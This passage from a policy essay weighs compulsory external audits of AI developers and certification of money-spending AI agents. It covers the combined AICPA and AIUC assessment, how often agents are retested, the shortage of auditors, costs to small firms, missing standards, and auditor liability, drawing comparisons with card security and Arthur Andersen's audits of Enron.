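Desai describes a combined assessment that became available in 2026. The AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, and a company called AIUC have combined a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, AIUC's certificate for AI agents. Accountants examine the company's controls, while technical testers test the agent, then retest it every quarter.

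Quarterly tests suit software that changes often. If a fault appears at a random moment and the next test catches it, it will last an average of about six and a half weeks with quarterly tests and six months with yearly ones. Six and a half weeks is still plenty of time for a fraudster to exploit it. A company that updates its assistant weekly will make about 13 changes between quarterly tests, and one of them might let the assistant pay new recipients without asking. It would be sensible to also require a new test whenever the company changes the underlying model or what the assistant may do without asking.

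A certificate for an AI agent that spends money could work better than an audit of a frontier developer because, as with card security, testers have clear faults to look for and somebody will notice the losses. But the certificate would be much weaker evidence about the underlying model, and a customer who sees a badge on the assistant may not realise this.

The seller still has an interest in passing customers quickly, as the allegations about Delve showed. Technical tests are harder to fake than a description of controls, but only if somebody occasionally repeats the tests.

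### Objections to compulsory audits

Few people can audit a frontier developer well. If a law increases demand for auditors faster than the supply of skilled ones can grow, companies could have to hire less skilled auditors. Six companies looking for auditors in the same four weeks of December will make the shortage worse. The best candidates may also already work for the developers or sell them advice.

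However, the supply of auditors responds to demand. At least 11 firms published audits under New York City's law within about 18 months, though many of the audits were poor. Much of the work of auditing an AI developer also needs no rare skill. An accountant could check whether a company provided the computing power it promised, or ran the tests it described. A good law would have auditors check facts like these first and add harder questions as they improve. In Illinois, that would make better use of the wait until 2028 than hoping that enough experts appear.

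Small companies have a better case against compulsory audits because much of the cost is fixed. If a serious audit costs $2 million, that is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 40% for a start-up that brings in $5 million. The start-up might close or sell itself to a large competitor. Desai warns that there will be gaps across the market if smaller firms can't afford assurance, and she thinks the demands should match the risks. Illinois deals with this by covering only large developers. But its law could then miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model, so it would be better to let the state extend the law to a company when there is evidence of such a model.

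Another objection is that nobody yet has a good standard to audit against. The Transparency Coalition says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk in the United States is a voluntary one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023. The card industry's assessors work through hundreds of detailed items, while an AI auditor may have to judge whether a risk assessment was "adequate". A premature standard could be worse than none if companies spend their time on old tests and neglect new dangers.

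This is a strong argument against a fixed national checklist in 2027, but a much weaker one against letting outside auditors in. METR needed no official standard to find that a staff survey in Anthropic's Risk Report had a small sample and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Auditors can check whether a company's public statements are true while experts are still arguing about what the company ought to do. California's working groups could then learn from real audits instead of writing rules for work that hardly anyone has done.

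Audits may also protect companies from blame. After an accident, a developer could tell a court that it had hired a respected firm, passed the audit and done everything the law required. Lawmakers might see the clean reports and decide against stronger rules. Managers could take more risks because they expect an auditor to share the responsibility.

The Transparency Coalition hopes that auditors' fear for their reputations will keep them honest, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came out. But the example also shows the limits of reputation, since Andersen had one of the best names in its profession and still approved the accounts. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, and being strict would have risked both fees. Enron's investors had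 already lost their money by the time Andersen's reputation suffered.

An audit can also make it harder for a company to avoid blame. If the auditor reports a fault and the board does nothing, the report becomes evidence against the company, as the warnings of Amazon's staff did. Lawmakers can help by stating that a clean audit never prevents an injured person from suing the developer. They could also let people who relied on a careless audit sue the auditor, which Merrick Bank tried to do after the CardSystems breach without knowing whether the law allowed it. Unlimited damages would deter the few people able to do this work, so a sensible law would probably cap damages and, as the card industry does, require auditors to carry insurance.
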